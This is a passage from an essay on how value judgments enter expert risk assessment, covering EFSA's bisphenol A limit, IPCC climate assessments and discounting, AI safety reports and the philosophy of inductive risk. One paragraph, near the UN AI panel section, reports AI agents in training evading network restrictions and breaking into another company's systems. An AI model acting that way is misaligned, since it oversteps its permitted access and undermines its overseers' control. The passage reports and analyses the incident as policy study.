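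8.2 ng ÷ (2.5 × 10 × 2) = 0.164 ng, or about 0.2 ng per kg per day

The final factor of 2 is the panel's response to uncertainty and the clearest value judgment in the calculation. The 8.2 nanograms is a cautious estimate of the dose at which the change in Th17 cells reaches a chosen size. The panel worried that the true dose might be lower, or that another harmful effect might begin at a lower dose. On average, the experts put the probability of this at between 57% and 73%, though individual answers ranged more widely and the experts disagreed substantially about the immune evidence. The panel considered that too high to accept, so it added a factor large enough to bring the probability down to 50%.

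The experts' probabilities are answers to a factual question, even if they are rough ones. But no experiment can show that 50% is the right probability to accept. A panel that was content with the original odds would have left out the 2 and set the limit at about 0.3 nanograms, while one that wanted to be 90% sure would have needed a larger factor. (An even chance here is not an even chance that people will come to harm, because the other factors leave a 25-fold margin on top.)

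### Settling the choices beforehand

Codex has managers make such choices before the assessment starts. A 1997 consultation by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, and the World Health Organization called the resulting instructions a *risk assessment policy* and described them as guidelines for "value judgements and policy choices". These are much the same choices that the Red Book called inference options. Under the 2003 principles, managers write this policy in consultation with the scientists and other interested parties. The scientists then report how uncertain they are, and managers are responsible for judging what that uncertainty means for the decision.

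EFSA's 2014 guidance on expert elicitation and 2018 guidance on uncertainty follow the same division. The question has to be precise enough for experts to give a meaningful probability, and risk managers should decide how much certainty is enough. For bisphenol A, the Commission might have told EFSA to count changes in immune cells as harm if they probably lead to disease, and to set the limit low enough to be 90% sure of preventing that harm.

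The Commission's request did not specify a level of certainty, and it left the protocol to EFSA, which published one in 2017 after consulting the public. Setting the protocol in advance was still useful, because the panel had to commit to rules for accepting studies before it knew what conclusion they would lead to. But scientists wrote those rules, and the panel itself chose the 50% figure.

Erik Millstone, a British researcher on science policy, has long argued that officials' assumptions shape assessments that are then presented as pure science. *Risk-assessment policies*, which he wrote with colleagues, examined practice at Codex and in five countries. It found that authorities always have a risk assessment policy and choose only whether to state it openly or leave it implicit. The bisphenol A case supports Millstone's criticism only in part. The Commission influenced the result by not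 asking for new exposure estimates, but the scientists themselves made the choices that changed the number most.

### The agencies that disagreed

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a stake in this because bisphenol A can get into medicines from their packaging and from factory equipment. In a joint report with EFSA on their dispute, EMA (2023) accepted that Th17 cells had increased in the mice, but not that this showed a danger to people, since no study had shown that the increase led to disease. It raised the same objection to the effects on ovaries and sperm. It also noted that the large US programme had found no immune effects at low doses in rats. EFSA replied that the programme had never examined Th17 cells in mice.

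Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, the BfR, also doubted that the effect was harmful or relevant to humans. It calculated a limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's, according to BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023). *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a 2023 commentary, defended EFSA. It argued that the weight of the evidence clearly supported the cut, and praised EFSA for using academic studies as well as the standardised tests that regulators usually rely on. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, a German scientific commission pointed out that official limits for bisphenol A differ by a factor of 250,000, and blamed this largely on the difficulty of choosing adequate studies.

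Some of this disagreement is factual. Better studies could in principle show whether a rise in Th17 cells makes disease more likely in people. But the agencies also disagree about how to treat the effect until then. They concluded that they could not converge on a limit, partly because they have different purposes and define harm differently. EMA weighs the benefits and risks of medicines, and a false alarm about packaging might deprive patients of a drug they need. EFSA's limit applies to everyone's daily intake over a lifetime, so missing a real danger could hurt far more people. Philosophers call this problem *inductive risk*. Each agency's standard of proof may suit its own job, in which case more data on mice won't end the dispute.

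### What the Commission did

The Commission accepted EFSA's figure and banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food. Member states approved the ban in July 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025), and it took effect in January 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) explains the ban. The old rules allowed up to 50 micrograms of bisphenol A per kilogram of food. At that concentration, a 60 kg adult would reach the new daily allowance by eating a quarter of a gram of food. The Commission could have set a much lower limit instead of a ban, but no laboratory method could reliably measure amounts that small.

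It made two exceptions. Companies may still use bisphenol A in certain filters that remove bacteria and viruses from foods such as milk, because nothing else works at commercial scale. They may also use it to coat tanks that hold more than 1,000 litres, because a ban would probably mean destroying large fixed tanks at "disproportionate costs". In both cases, the chemical must not be detectable in the food. Since an amendment by the European Commission in February 2026, the standard test must be able to detect 1 microgram per kilogram. Twelve grams of food just below that level would still give an adult the full tolerable intake. The Commission expects the real amounts to be too small to matter, because food spends little time in a filter and a large tank has little surface for its volume.

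This part of the system worked as its designers intended. The Commission published a document under its own name in which it weighed the cost of scrapping tanks against a small risk. Anyone who thinks the tanks should be scrapped can see which judgment to dispute. If EFSA had quietly raised its limit to spare the tanks, only a toxicologist would have noticed the change.

The ban is a less clear example of this separation, because the panel's figure left the Commission with little to decide. If EFSA had set the German figure, most of the gap between the limit and people's estimated exposure would have disappeared. An adult's daily allowance would have been 12 micrograms, which laboratories can measure in food, so the Commission could realistically have chosen between a stricter limit and a ban. The decision to count a change in mouse immune cells as harm was formally scientific, but it probably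 affected the outcome more than anything the Commission weighed afterward.

Since 20 July 2026, the EU has barred companies from putting most new cans, bottles and other food packaging made with bisphenol A on its market. The ban will apply from January 2028 to packaging for preserved fruit, vegetables and fish, and to cans with the chemical only in their outer coating.

### Is the separation possible?

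Vareman and Persson (2010), in *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?*, asked whether the two jobs are separable even in principle. In their view, the separation is meant to make management serve society's goals and to keep political views from influencing the assessment of the facts. That would require assessors to use only scientific values, such as accuracy. They compared a risk assessment with a model piece of ordinary science and concluded that values from outside science enter both. This is a problem for anyone who defends the separation as a way to keep such values out. It is also some comfort to risk assessors, because it suggests that their work is no less scientific than other research.

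Elliott, a philosopher of science who presented his paper at EFSA's own conference, proposes managing values instead of trying to keep them out. Scientists should disclose the judgments they make, make them in line with society's broad priorities, and discuss the important ones with the people they affect. EFSA already does some of this. The panel published its experts' probabilities and its reason for the factor of 2, so anyone who disagrees with the factor can remove it and recalculate the limit. Readers can't remove the panel's reliance on the Th17 cells in the same way. Those who prefer EMA's definition of harm can learn from EFSA's opinion that the limit would be higher, but would need a new analysis to find out by how much. Elliott admits that openness doesn't fully solve this problem, that public discussion of every technical detail is unrealistic, and that groups with money tend to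 do best when regulators open up the process.

Under his very broad definition, a judgment is value-laden if evidence and logic leave it open and it has important social consequences, even if the scientist never thinks about those consequences. A panel that picks one of two equally good statistical models is therefore making a value-laden judgment whenever the choice affects the limit. That doesn't mean the public should help choose the model. The 50% is different, because a citizen who knows no toxicology can have a sensible opinion about how sure to be.

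The best argument for separate institutions is that a minister who will have to answer for a collapse in beef sales shouldn't also write the estimate of how dangerous beef is. This argument doesn't require assessments to be free of values, so someone can accept everything that Elliott, Millstone, and Vareman and Persson say about values and still want that protection. The bisphenol A case gives this argument modest support. The plastics industry and two public agencies attacked the draft, and the panel still published a limit 20,000 times lower than the old one, though five times higher than its draft. One case can't show what a less independent panel would have done, and an independent panel can still be wrong. Independence also has a drawback when the panel makes value judgments, because voters can't remove its members.

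### The rules in 2026

The version of the law that took effect in January 2026 keeps the division of labour between EFSA and the Commission. The law already required EFSA to work with another EU agency to resolve a scientific disagreement or else explain it in a public joint document, which is why EFSA and EMA wrote their report on bisphenol A. Under an amendment that the European Parliament and Council passed in November 2025, the joint report must also give the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method. While they try to resolve it, the bodies must now bear in mind a policy goal, which is to protect health and the environment to a high standard. Under the Codex rules, by contrast, considerations other than science should not affect the scientific basis of an assessment, according to the FAO.

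## Climate: results reported under stated value assumptions

EFSA's bisphenol A panel accepted a 50% chance that harm begins at a lower dose than it had assumed, and published a single limit on that basis. It could have published a limit for each of several levels of certainty and let the Commission choose. Climate scientists often work more like this, trying to show what follows under each of several value assumptions and leaving governments to choose among them.

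### Declining to define "dangerous"

In Article 2 of the 1992 UN climate convention, governments set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without specifying the level. The natural body to ask was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. But whether a level is dangerous depends on values as well as facts. The governments of a low-lying island and a cold, mountainous country could accept the same forecast of sea-level rise and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

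The IPCC declined to define "dangerous". In its 2001 synthesis report, it said that science can inform decisions about what is dangerous, but that those decisions are value judgments, which societies make through politics. It offered five "reasons for concern" instead. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues explain in *Burning Embers* that IPCC authors had realised no single measure would do, because people care about money, lives and ecosystems. The five reasons were threats to unique systems (such as coral reefs, tropical glaciers and indigenous communities), extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm between rich and poor countries, the total damage worldwide, and sudden large events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Readers can look at the category that covers what they care about most, whether that is reefs or world income.

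For its 2007 assessment, the IPCC listed seven criteria for choosing which concerns to include, among them how large an impact would be, how soon it would come and whether it would be reversible. It applied six of them and left out the importance of whatever was at risk, because it thought policymakers should judge that. This boundary is less clear in practice, since coral reefs would probably not have their own heading if the IPCC had thought them unimportant.

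In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set the goal of holding warming "well below 2 °C", after IPCC reports had shown increasingly high risks beyond 1.5 or 2 °C.

### Where the colours change

The IPCC illustrates the reasons for concern with diagrams known as burning embers. Each one is a vertical bar, like a thermometer, on which height stands for global warming and colour for the level of risk. The 2001 version ran from white through yellow to red. Its authors avoided green because readers might have taken it to mean safe. The colours have had these meanings since the assessment of 2013–14, which added purple:

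| Colour | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Scientists can't detect any impact and attribute it to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | They can do both, with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Severe and widespread impacts |
| Purple | Very high | Very high on every criterion, including irreversible harm and limits to adaptation |

The change from white to yellow is mostly factual, although someone has to decide how much confidence is enough. The change from yellow to red depends more on values, because someone has to decide what counts as severe.

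For years the authors settled these boundaries in meetings and kept no systematic record of how they did so. A 2019 IPCC report on land used a more formal procedure, which Zommers and colleagues describe. The team first collected evidence from more than 300 journal articles in a shared database and agreed on thresholds for each level of risk. Eight of the report's authors then separately estimated the temperatures at which each bar should change colour, giving a lowest, a highest and a best estimate with reasons. They saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. Finally, they discussed every boundary with a facilitator until they agreed.

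This procedure sorts factual estimates using thresholds that depend on values. The team counted a risk as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people or to affect between 50 and 300 million hectares, an area between the sizes of Spain and India. Placing these two harms at the same level is a value judgment that no experiment could confirm.

Suppose that food shortages would affect 1 million people at 1.5°C of warming and 10 million at 2.5°C. The bar turns red at 1.5°C if high risk starts at 1 million people, and at 2.5°C if it starts at 10 million. Better crop science could change both temperatures, but it couldn't determine which threshold to use.

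Changes in definition can also look like changes in the climate. In the 2001 report, the risk of sudden large events became high at about 5.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. By 2018 the figure was below 2°C. Zommers and colleagues, many of whom worked on these assessments, attribute most such changes to new evidence, particularly about ice sheets. But the temperature boundaries for extreme weather rose between the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments, probably in part because the IPCC had begun to require that impacts be attributable to climate change.

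Readers who would set a threshold elsewhere need to know how the experts placed each boundary. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, put every ember since 2001 into one database. They recovered the temperatures for all of them, but the reports hadn't always recorded why a bar changed colour at a given temperature. Critics have also asked the IPCC to publish the full range of its experts' judgments, not only the consensus.

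### What a harm in 100 years is worth today

The embers cover how bad climate change could get, but not how much people should pay now to prevent it. Most of the cost of cutting emissions falls on people alive today and most of the benefit goes to people who aren't born yet, so economists have to decide how much a future dollar counts. They usually use a formula named after the British philosopher Frank Ramsey:

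r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a cost or benefit counts for less with each year of delay, and δ (delta) is the part of r due to delay alone. Yearly growth in consumption per person is g, and η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

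The growth rate g is a factual question, though it is hard to forecast over a century. The other two terms are mainly ethical. Choosing δ means deciding whether a person's welfare matters less because she will be born later, and choosing η means deciding how much more a dollar matters to a poorer person, who in this case is usually someone alive today.

The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate policy for the British government in 2006, used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%. This gave a rate of 1.4%, so $100 of damage in 100 years counted as 100 ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰, or about $25 today. The economist William Nordhaus used δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and g = 2%. This gave a rate of 5.5%, so the same damage counted as about 47 cents. Someone using Stern's numbers would pay about 50 times as much to prevent it.

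The formula has separate terms for ethics and economic growth, so anyone can check how much of this gap comes from the factual disagreement. Each of the two middle rows below combines one economist's ethics with the other's growth forecast.

| Ethics (δ and η) | Growth forecast (g) | Discount rate | Value today of $100 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | Stern | 1.4% | $25 |
| Stern | Nordhaus | 2.1% | $12.50 |
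| Nordhaus | Stern | 4.1% | $1.80 |
| Nordhaus | Nordhaus | 5.5% | $0.47 |

Replacing Stern's growth forecast with Nordhaus's halves the value of the damage, while replacing Stern's ethical parameters instead divides it by about 14. So economists who agree about future growth could still be far apart on climate policy. The two kinds of disagreement also interact, because growth matters more to someone with a high η. Under Nordhaus's ethical parameters, the same change in forecast divides the value by nearly four (last two rows).

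The labels "factual" and "ethical" need some qualification. Stern thought that a person's date of birth should make no difference. His 0.1% allowed only for the chance that humanity won't survive to benefit, which is a factual estimate and implies an almost 10% chance of extinction within a century. Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the discount rate would roughly match the returns people earn on investments. Those returns are a fact about markets, but whether a government should use them to weigh the interests of unborn people is a value question.

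Stern's critics objected to his low discount rate, but many were also disappointed that he hadn't shown how his conclusions would change with other rates. Dietz, who had worked on Stern's review, and Morton compare it with the British nuclear waste committee. They write that Stern seemed to be imposing one view of fairness between generations without being open about it. They think this made the review less persuasive, and that asking the public what it felt it owed to future people would have given Stern an answer to his critics.

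Publishing results at several discount rates isn't hard. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%. A reader who rejects the 2% rate can use one of the other estimates.

### Asking experts about each term

A survey that asks economists only for their preferred discount rate has the same problem as the survey in which two respondents both rated an AI risk at 7. One economist might recommend 2% because she expects fast growth, and another because he thinks later harms matter less.

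*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) therefore asked more than 200 experts about each component separately. The most common answer for δ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, because some experts gave much higher numbers. The median was 1 for η and 1.6% for growth. The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate than about its components. Their median recommended rate was 2%, which more than three-quarters considered acceptable.

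The survey also showed a limit to splitting answers into components. Most of the experts recommended a rate that differed from the one the formula produces from their own components. Some may have had good reasons, since the simple formula leaves out considerations such as environmental losses that money can't replace and uncertainty about growth. An analyst who had asked only for the components and calculated the rate would have attributed to many of these experts a rate they didn't recommend.

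The experts were mostly economists who had published on discounting, which qualifies them better to forecast growth than to say what people owe future generations. The same team later put similar questions to philosophers and summarised the finding in the title of a 2023 paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. This agreement is reassuring for anyone who has to choose a rate soon, but it may not last, because evidence that undermines one group's reasons could leave the other's intact. Philosophers also have no mandate to choose for everyone else, although they have probably thought harder about the arguments than most voters.

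### Experts as mapmakers

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch turned this way of working into a general model in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). In their model, experts act as mapmakers who describe several routes that policy could take, with the goals, costs and side effects of each, and state the value assumptions behind them. Politicians and the public choose a route, and the experts revise the map once they see the results.

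Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that learning about the means can change people's minds about the goals, so politicians can't fix the goals first and then ask experts for the best means. A government that had decided to stop warming at 1.5°C might reasonably reconsider if it learned that this would take so much farmland for energy crops that food prices would double. Experts therefore have to explore several goals, including some that the government didn't ask about. This gives them a larger role than EFSA has but less power to decide, since they aren't supposed to give a single answer.

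The main objection is that nobody can model every scenario, so choosing which ones to run already involves value judgments. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the IPCC, made this argument about removing carbon dioxide from the air. Most of the scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report that kept warming to about 2°C relied on removing huge amounts of it later in the century, largely by burning crops for energy and burying the emissions. Hardly anyone had tried this at scale. Beck and Mahony argued that including it in so many scenarios helped make it look realistic before the public had debated whether to rely on it.

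Part of the reason was the discount rate. The computer models behind these scenarios calculate the cheapest way to meet a target, and discounting makes a cost in 2080 count for less. Emmerling and colleagues (2019) found that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% more than halved the emissions in excess of the carbon budget that later removals had to offset. A politician comparing two of these scenarios might not know that both depended partly on a judgment about future generations.

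The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C partly answered the objection by presenting four illustrative routes. One cut energy demand so far that it needed no bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, while another relied on it heavily. Someone still had to choose the four, but readers could now see what they would have to accept to avoid the technology. The objection seems to justify making more maps and disclosing more about how the models produce them, but not abandoning the maps altogether.

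Governments can also object to what an assessment reports. When they met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary of the volume Edenhofer had co-chaired, they removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, leaving them only in the longer underlying report. The dispute was more about the grouping than the data. Grouping countries by income could affect arguments over who should pay.

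### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned a similar assessment for AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting *International AI Safety Report*. Its first edition came out in January 2025, an update followed that October, and the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments, by contrast, approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

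The writers state that they make no specific policy recommendations, and they are generally careful to separate factual questions from value questions. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. How to balance those two errors is partly a value question, which the writers leave open. They do write that risks "must be effectively managed" if AI is to reach its full potential. That is a kind of value judgment, but probably one that Mazur thought harmless because every side shares it.

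The choice of subject matters more. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues openly narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, for the sensible reasons that uncertainty is high there and other bodies cover the rest. Even so, a minister who relies on the 2026 edition will find a section on losing control of AI but none on copyright.

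### The UN's scientific panel

One of those other bodies is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and may not deal with military uses. Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies have to suit political realities without letting politics influence the science. He argues that they lose authority if they fail at either.

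In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) committed to being "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase long associated with the IPCC. It has only partly kept this commitment. One table that meets it compares four ways of releasing an AI model, from fully proprietary to fully open, without ranking them. The table shows that as models become more open, outsiders gain control and developers lose the ability to prevent misuse.

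Other passages come close to recommendations. The panel wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to serve more of the world's languages and cultures. It called forums where AI developers, governments and scientists can talk "critical", and described a platform based at the UN, its own parent body, as a promising option. Adding the goal easily turns such statements into factual ones. For example, the panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". If governments want Tigrinya speakers to be able to use AI safely in hospitals, somebody will have to pay for better systems. Without a stated goal, the panel has made the value judgment itself. Its executive summary also presents the evidence dilemma less evenly than Bengio and colleagues do, because it mentions the danger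 of acting too late but not the danger of acting too early.

The people presenting the report went further. Ressa said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's July press release (2026) that the risks to societies, security and the human species "are too high", which is a judgment about what is acceptable. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Guterres isn't a member of the panel, and urging governments to act is part of his job. He also distinguished the science from the decision when he said "What we do with it is now up to all of us" (UN News, 2026). Ressa's remark is more of a problem because she co-chairs the panel, so readers could easily take her opinion for one of its findings.

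In September the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It examined how, between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations. But in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a panel member said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service then reported the brief as a call for action, and Global Issues carried the story as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

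The objection about choosing scenarios applies here too. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel began with this incident and why it treated the incident as a problem with AI agents. They see the incident as a familiar failure of company security and oversight. The obvious remedy is technical research if the problem is the model's goals, but legal liability if it is the company's conduct. They think the panel's framing favoured the technical remedy before anyone had compared the two.

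They have a point about framing, but they acknowledge that the panel did discuss liability. The panel also reported that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. "Corporate misbehaviour" is a loaded description too. The two accounts can both be true, since a company can be careless with a system that has learned to pursue the wrong goals. A brief that set out the benefits and drawbacks of each remedy would have been more useful than either framing alone.

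Such a comparison would be harder to make than a table of discount rates. Economists have rough estimates of climate damage that they can use to show what follows from each ethical view, but the UN panel considers that no reliable estimate exists for the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction. The panel could still report how likely a disaster would have to be for a given safeguard to be worth its cost. By expected cost alone, a $1 billion safeguard that halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is worth buying if the chance without it is above 0.2%. Governments could then debate whether the real chance is above that threshold and whether expected cost is the right standard.

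The later *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) listed in November 2026, fits the mapmaker model better. According to UNIN's summary, the panel found several workable ways for countries to build up their ability to use AI and left them to choose according to their own needs and priorities. Leaving the choice to each country is easier here than it is for decisions about how much risk of losing control of AI to accept. A country that accepts more of that risk may be accepting it for everyone else, whereas one that builds farming tools instead of a frontier model imposes little on its neighbours.

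## How values enter experts' probability estimates

A government that will pay for a safeguard only if the chance of disaster is above 0.2% needs someone to estimate that chance. Separating factual questions from value questions assumes that experts can make this estimate without their own values affecting it. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether even a perfectly disciplined scientist could do this, and psychologists have collected evidence on what people, including some experts, actually do.

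### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, tried to show that ethical judgments are part of science itself. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) He thought the usual arguments for this were weak. Values obviously influence what scientists choose to study, but a critic can reply that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner's own argument is about how an investigation ends:

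1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter.
4. Therefore scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgments.

Richard Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Suppose that selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one. Then selling the drug is better only if the probability that it is safe is above 99.9%. If selling defective buckles is exactly as bad as scrapping good ones, selling them is better whenever the probability that they are good is above 50%. This is the problem of inductive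 risk, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) faced over bisphenol A.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the premise that a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis will therefore give either the vet or the doctor the wrong answer. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both the same probability and let each decide how to act on it.

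Jeffrey's view is the philosophical basis for asking experts only for probabilities. He acknowledged that he had no satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and he noted that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving a probability that they are true. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his view, but thought they couldn't rescue Rudner's.

Rudner had already argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of, say, 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, which also takes a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. This seems to commit him to giving a probability that the 3% is right, then a probability for that probability, and so on forever. In practice the chain is short, because a toxicologist can stop after saying how much she trusts her statistics and her tissue samples.

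Rudner is right that deciding when an estimate is ready involves a value judgment. An expert who has reached 3% after a month's work has to decide whether to publish or keep checking for another month, and that should depend partly on how much harm an error would do. But that potential harm gives her no reason to write 6% instead of 3%.

### Two roles for values

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument around 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. In *Values in Science*, she argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. People rely on what scientists say, so scientists must consider the consequences of being wrong.

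Douglas limits the role that values may play in science. She says values play a *direct* role when they are themselves the reason for a choice, as when a researcher gives up an experiment because it would make monkeys suffer. They play an *indirect* role when they only help decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Both roles are acceptable when scientists choose a topic or method. When scientists interpret evidence, moral and political values may play only the indirect role, because otherwise a scientist could believe something simply because she wanted it to be true.

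Douglas's main example is a study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Toxicologists disagreed about which slides showed cancer, and redoing the study would have cost millions of dollars. In a hypothetical case with 100 exposed and 100 unexposed rats, each group has 15 clear cancers, and the exposed group also has 10 doubtful ones. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancer finds a rate of 25% in the exposed rats and 15% in the unexposed rats, while one who doesn't count them finds no difference. On Douglas's view, the pathologist may consider how bad it would be to miss a carcinogen when she decides how sure to be before calling a slide malignant, but wanting dioxin banned is not an acceptable reason to call it malignant.

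The distinction works reasonably well for someone who has to say yes or no, but it is less helpful to a regulator who wants to combine the pathologist's count with his own view of how cautious to be. He can't tell from the 25% whether she wanted a ban or merely set a low bar for calling a slide malignant, so he may add a safety margin without realising that she has already added one. She could avoid this by reporting 15 clear cancers and 10 doubtful ones, which is close to what Jeffrey wanted.

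Douglas admits that scientists' reasoning isn't always transparent, even to themselves. She suggests watching how they respond to new evidence. A scientist who doesn't change their view when the uncertainty shrinks either has extreme views about which errors matter or is using values in place of evidence.

### Hedging until the claim is safe

Gregor Betz (*In defence of the value free ideal*, 2013) thinks scientists can avoid making value judgments by claiming less. He grants that a scientist who has to give a plain answer under uncertainty must take a risk that evidence alone can't justify. But she can instead report a range, say only that an outcome is possible, or attach a condition, as in "if a 5% error rate is acceptable, then dioxin causes cancer at this dose". Betz thinks she should keep weakening the claim until it is as certain as the facts that policymakers already take for granted,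 such as that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic.

Conditional advice can also help people apply their own values. A seismologist who puts the chance of a major earthquake this week at 5% could tell residents to leave if they think being caught at home would be at least 20 times (1 divided by 0.05) as bad as leaving unnecessarily. She doesn't have to decide how much anyone should value staying home for the week.

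Douglas had anticipated this kind of argument and objected that every statement of uncertainty is itself uncertain, and that deciding the remaining doubt doesn't matter is a moral judgment. Betz replies that some hedged claims leave no doubt worth worrying about, since a statement such as "We do not know how likely this is" can be about as certain as anything in science.

Betz seems to be right about that, but the safest claims are often the least useful. It is beyond reasonable doubt that an AI catastrophe is possible, but a government can't learn from this whether the chance is above 0.2%. An expert who wants to be more useful has to make a claim that is more likely to be wrong. How far she should go depends on whether it is worse to mislead the government or to leave it without guidance, which is a value judgment. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, also find Betz's defence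 of value-free science unconvincing, although they see some merit in his suggestion that there are political principles in favour of hedging.

Katie Steele's objection concerns the form in which advisers must report. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, she accepts that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument and tries to repair it. One repair distinguishes private from public decisions. A scientist may not choose her degree of belief, but she does choose to report it to a government.

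Values can also enter when experts report a probability on a coarse scale such as the IPCC's, where "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%. Suppose a team's evidence supports a probability somewhere between 85% and 95%. "Very likely" might overstate it. "Likely" is correct, but a minister who reads it may imagine 70% and prepare too little. The team has to consider which misunderstanding would be worse, even if its members have no values at stake in the science. Steele's point that choosing a term requires a value judgment holds for cases near a boundary. A team that can write "85–95%" largely avoids this choice, and the IPCC's guidance allows such ranges where the evidence supports them.

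Coarse scales can also keep small influences of values from changing an expert's estimate. Eric Winsberg has argued that values enter climate probabilities through the models, because modellers spent decades deciding which predictions mattered most and nobody can now trace the effects of all those decisions. Wendy Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, replies that many of the decisions had practical causes, such as a team already having the computer code for one process and not for another. She adds that a small change in the models will alter a precise probability but will often leave "likely" as "likely". However, if an estimate is near the boundary between two categories, a small influence can move it into the next one, and rounding then makes that influence look larger than it was.

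Parker also noticed that experts sometimes publish probabilities they wouldn't fully endorse. One prominent climate study told users they could rely on its results between the 10% and 90% levels, but acknowledged elsewhere that it had left out some significant sources of uncertainty. People running an elicitation can guard against this by asking experts whether the number describes their own belief or only a model's output.

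Elliott concludes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that the ideal is very difficult to maintain in its traditional form. This seems fair, since values affect which models exist, when an estimate is ready, how precise it should be and which word to use for it. But these arguments give an expert no reason to raise her probability because the outcome would be terrible. Jeffrey's division of labour can still serve as a rule about what an expert's probability should mean, even if it fails as a description of value-free science.

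### What people do with things they like or dread

People who like a technology tend to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who dislike it do the reverse. This pattern is probably the opposite of the real one, in which riskier technologies tend to be more useful, since people have little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. Psychologists call the pattern in people's judgments the *affect heuristic*, because people seem to consult a general feeling about the technology instead of considering its risks and benefits separately.

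Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in 2000. In one experiment, the link between low risk and high benefit became stronger when people had to answer quickly. In another, they gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People told only that the benefits were high also judged the risks to be lower. Emir Efendić and colleagues later repeated the second experiment with much larger samples and again found the strong link, except that telling people the benefits were low didn't change their view of the risks.

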